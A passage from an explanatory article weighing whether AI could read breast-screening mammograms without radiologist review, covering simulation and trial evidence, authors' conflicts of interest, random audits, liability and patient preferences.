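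In breast screening, the PRAIM simulation suggests that radiologists could skip the examinations tagged as normal with little loss of detection, and spend the time saved on women with suspicious images.

Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that some studies still find doctors as good as AI or better, and that language models remain unpredictable in some circumstances. Several of their comparisons are also skewed in the AI's favor. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians on a subset of them. But those physicians were 20 internists, not the specialists who would normally see such patients. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company in this field, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

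### The argument for keeping it

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it. The experiments that favour AI alone leave some practical objections to removing physicians unresolved. They give the AI cases it can process, but in the Scottish GEMINI study, the AI rejected about a tenth of the mammograms it received, and somebody had to read those.

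Comparing an AI's readings with human ones can also expose a fault. When Google's system ran silently in London, its recall rate was much higher than the first readers', which showed that its threshold needed changing. If nobody had read the same mammograms, staff could have compared the AI's rate only with older records, and would have had more trouble telling whether the AI or the patients had changed.

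Price's random audits could replace some of this. A programme whose AI cleared 100,000 women a year could have radiologists read a random 5% of those mammograms without seeing the AI's output. Those 5,000 readings would be enough to notice a large fault and keep the radiologists in some practice, but too few to reveal a small fall in sensitivity. The radiologists would also miss cancers that nobody can see on a mammogram, so the programme would still have to follow the women for years.

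The case for removing the radiologist's check is stronger when the AI flags a patient for a safe and accurate test than when it clears her. The test corrects false alarms, and a radiologist who vetoes flags beforehand may discard real cancers. In the Swedish MRI trial, women qualified for a scan on the AI's score, and no radiologist had to agree. When the AI clears a patient, nothing further happens, so a mistake can go unnoticed for years. Yet most of the time AI could save in screening comes from clearances, because it clears far more women than it flags.

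A trial could settle part of the dispute by randomly choosing which of the patients cleared by the AI also get a human reading, then counting the diseases that surface later in each group. MASAI did not do this, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Even a good result would not settle who is responsible for mistakes. If no doctor reviews a case, a patient whose cancer the AI missed can't reasonably blame a doctor, and the hospital and the AI's maker would need to agree in advance who compensates her. This might correct the shift of responsibility that Toro-Tobon describes, or it might leave patients with nobody to hold accountable. Madanay and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people resist medical AI partly because they believe it can't be held accountable and fear it will overlook what is particular about them.

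Patients might change their minds if they knew how accurate the system and the doctor each were. In Madanay's experiment, though, the radiologist's advice influenced their choice of scan more than the AI's did, so some patients would probably want a radiologist's opinion even if it made the result slightly less accurate. A hospital could offer them a human reading on request, which would cost much less than having radiologists read every scan.
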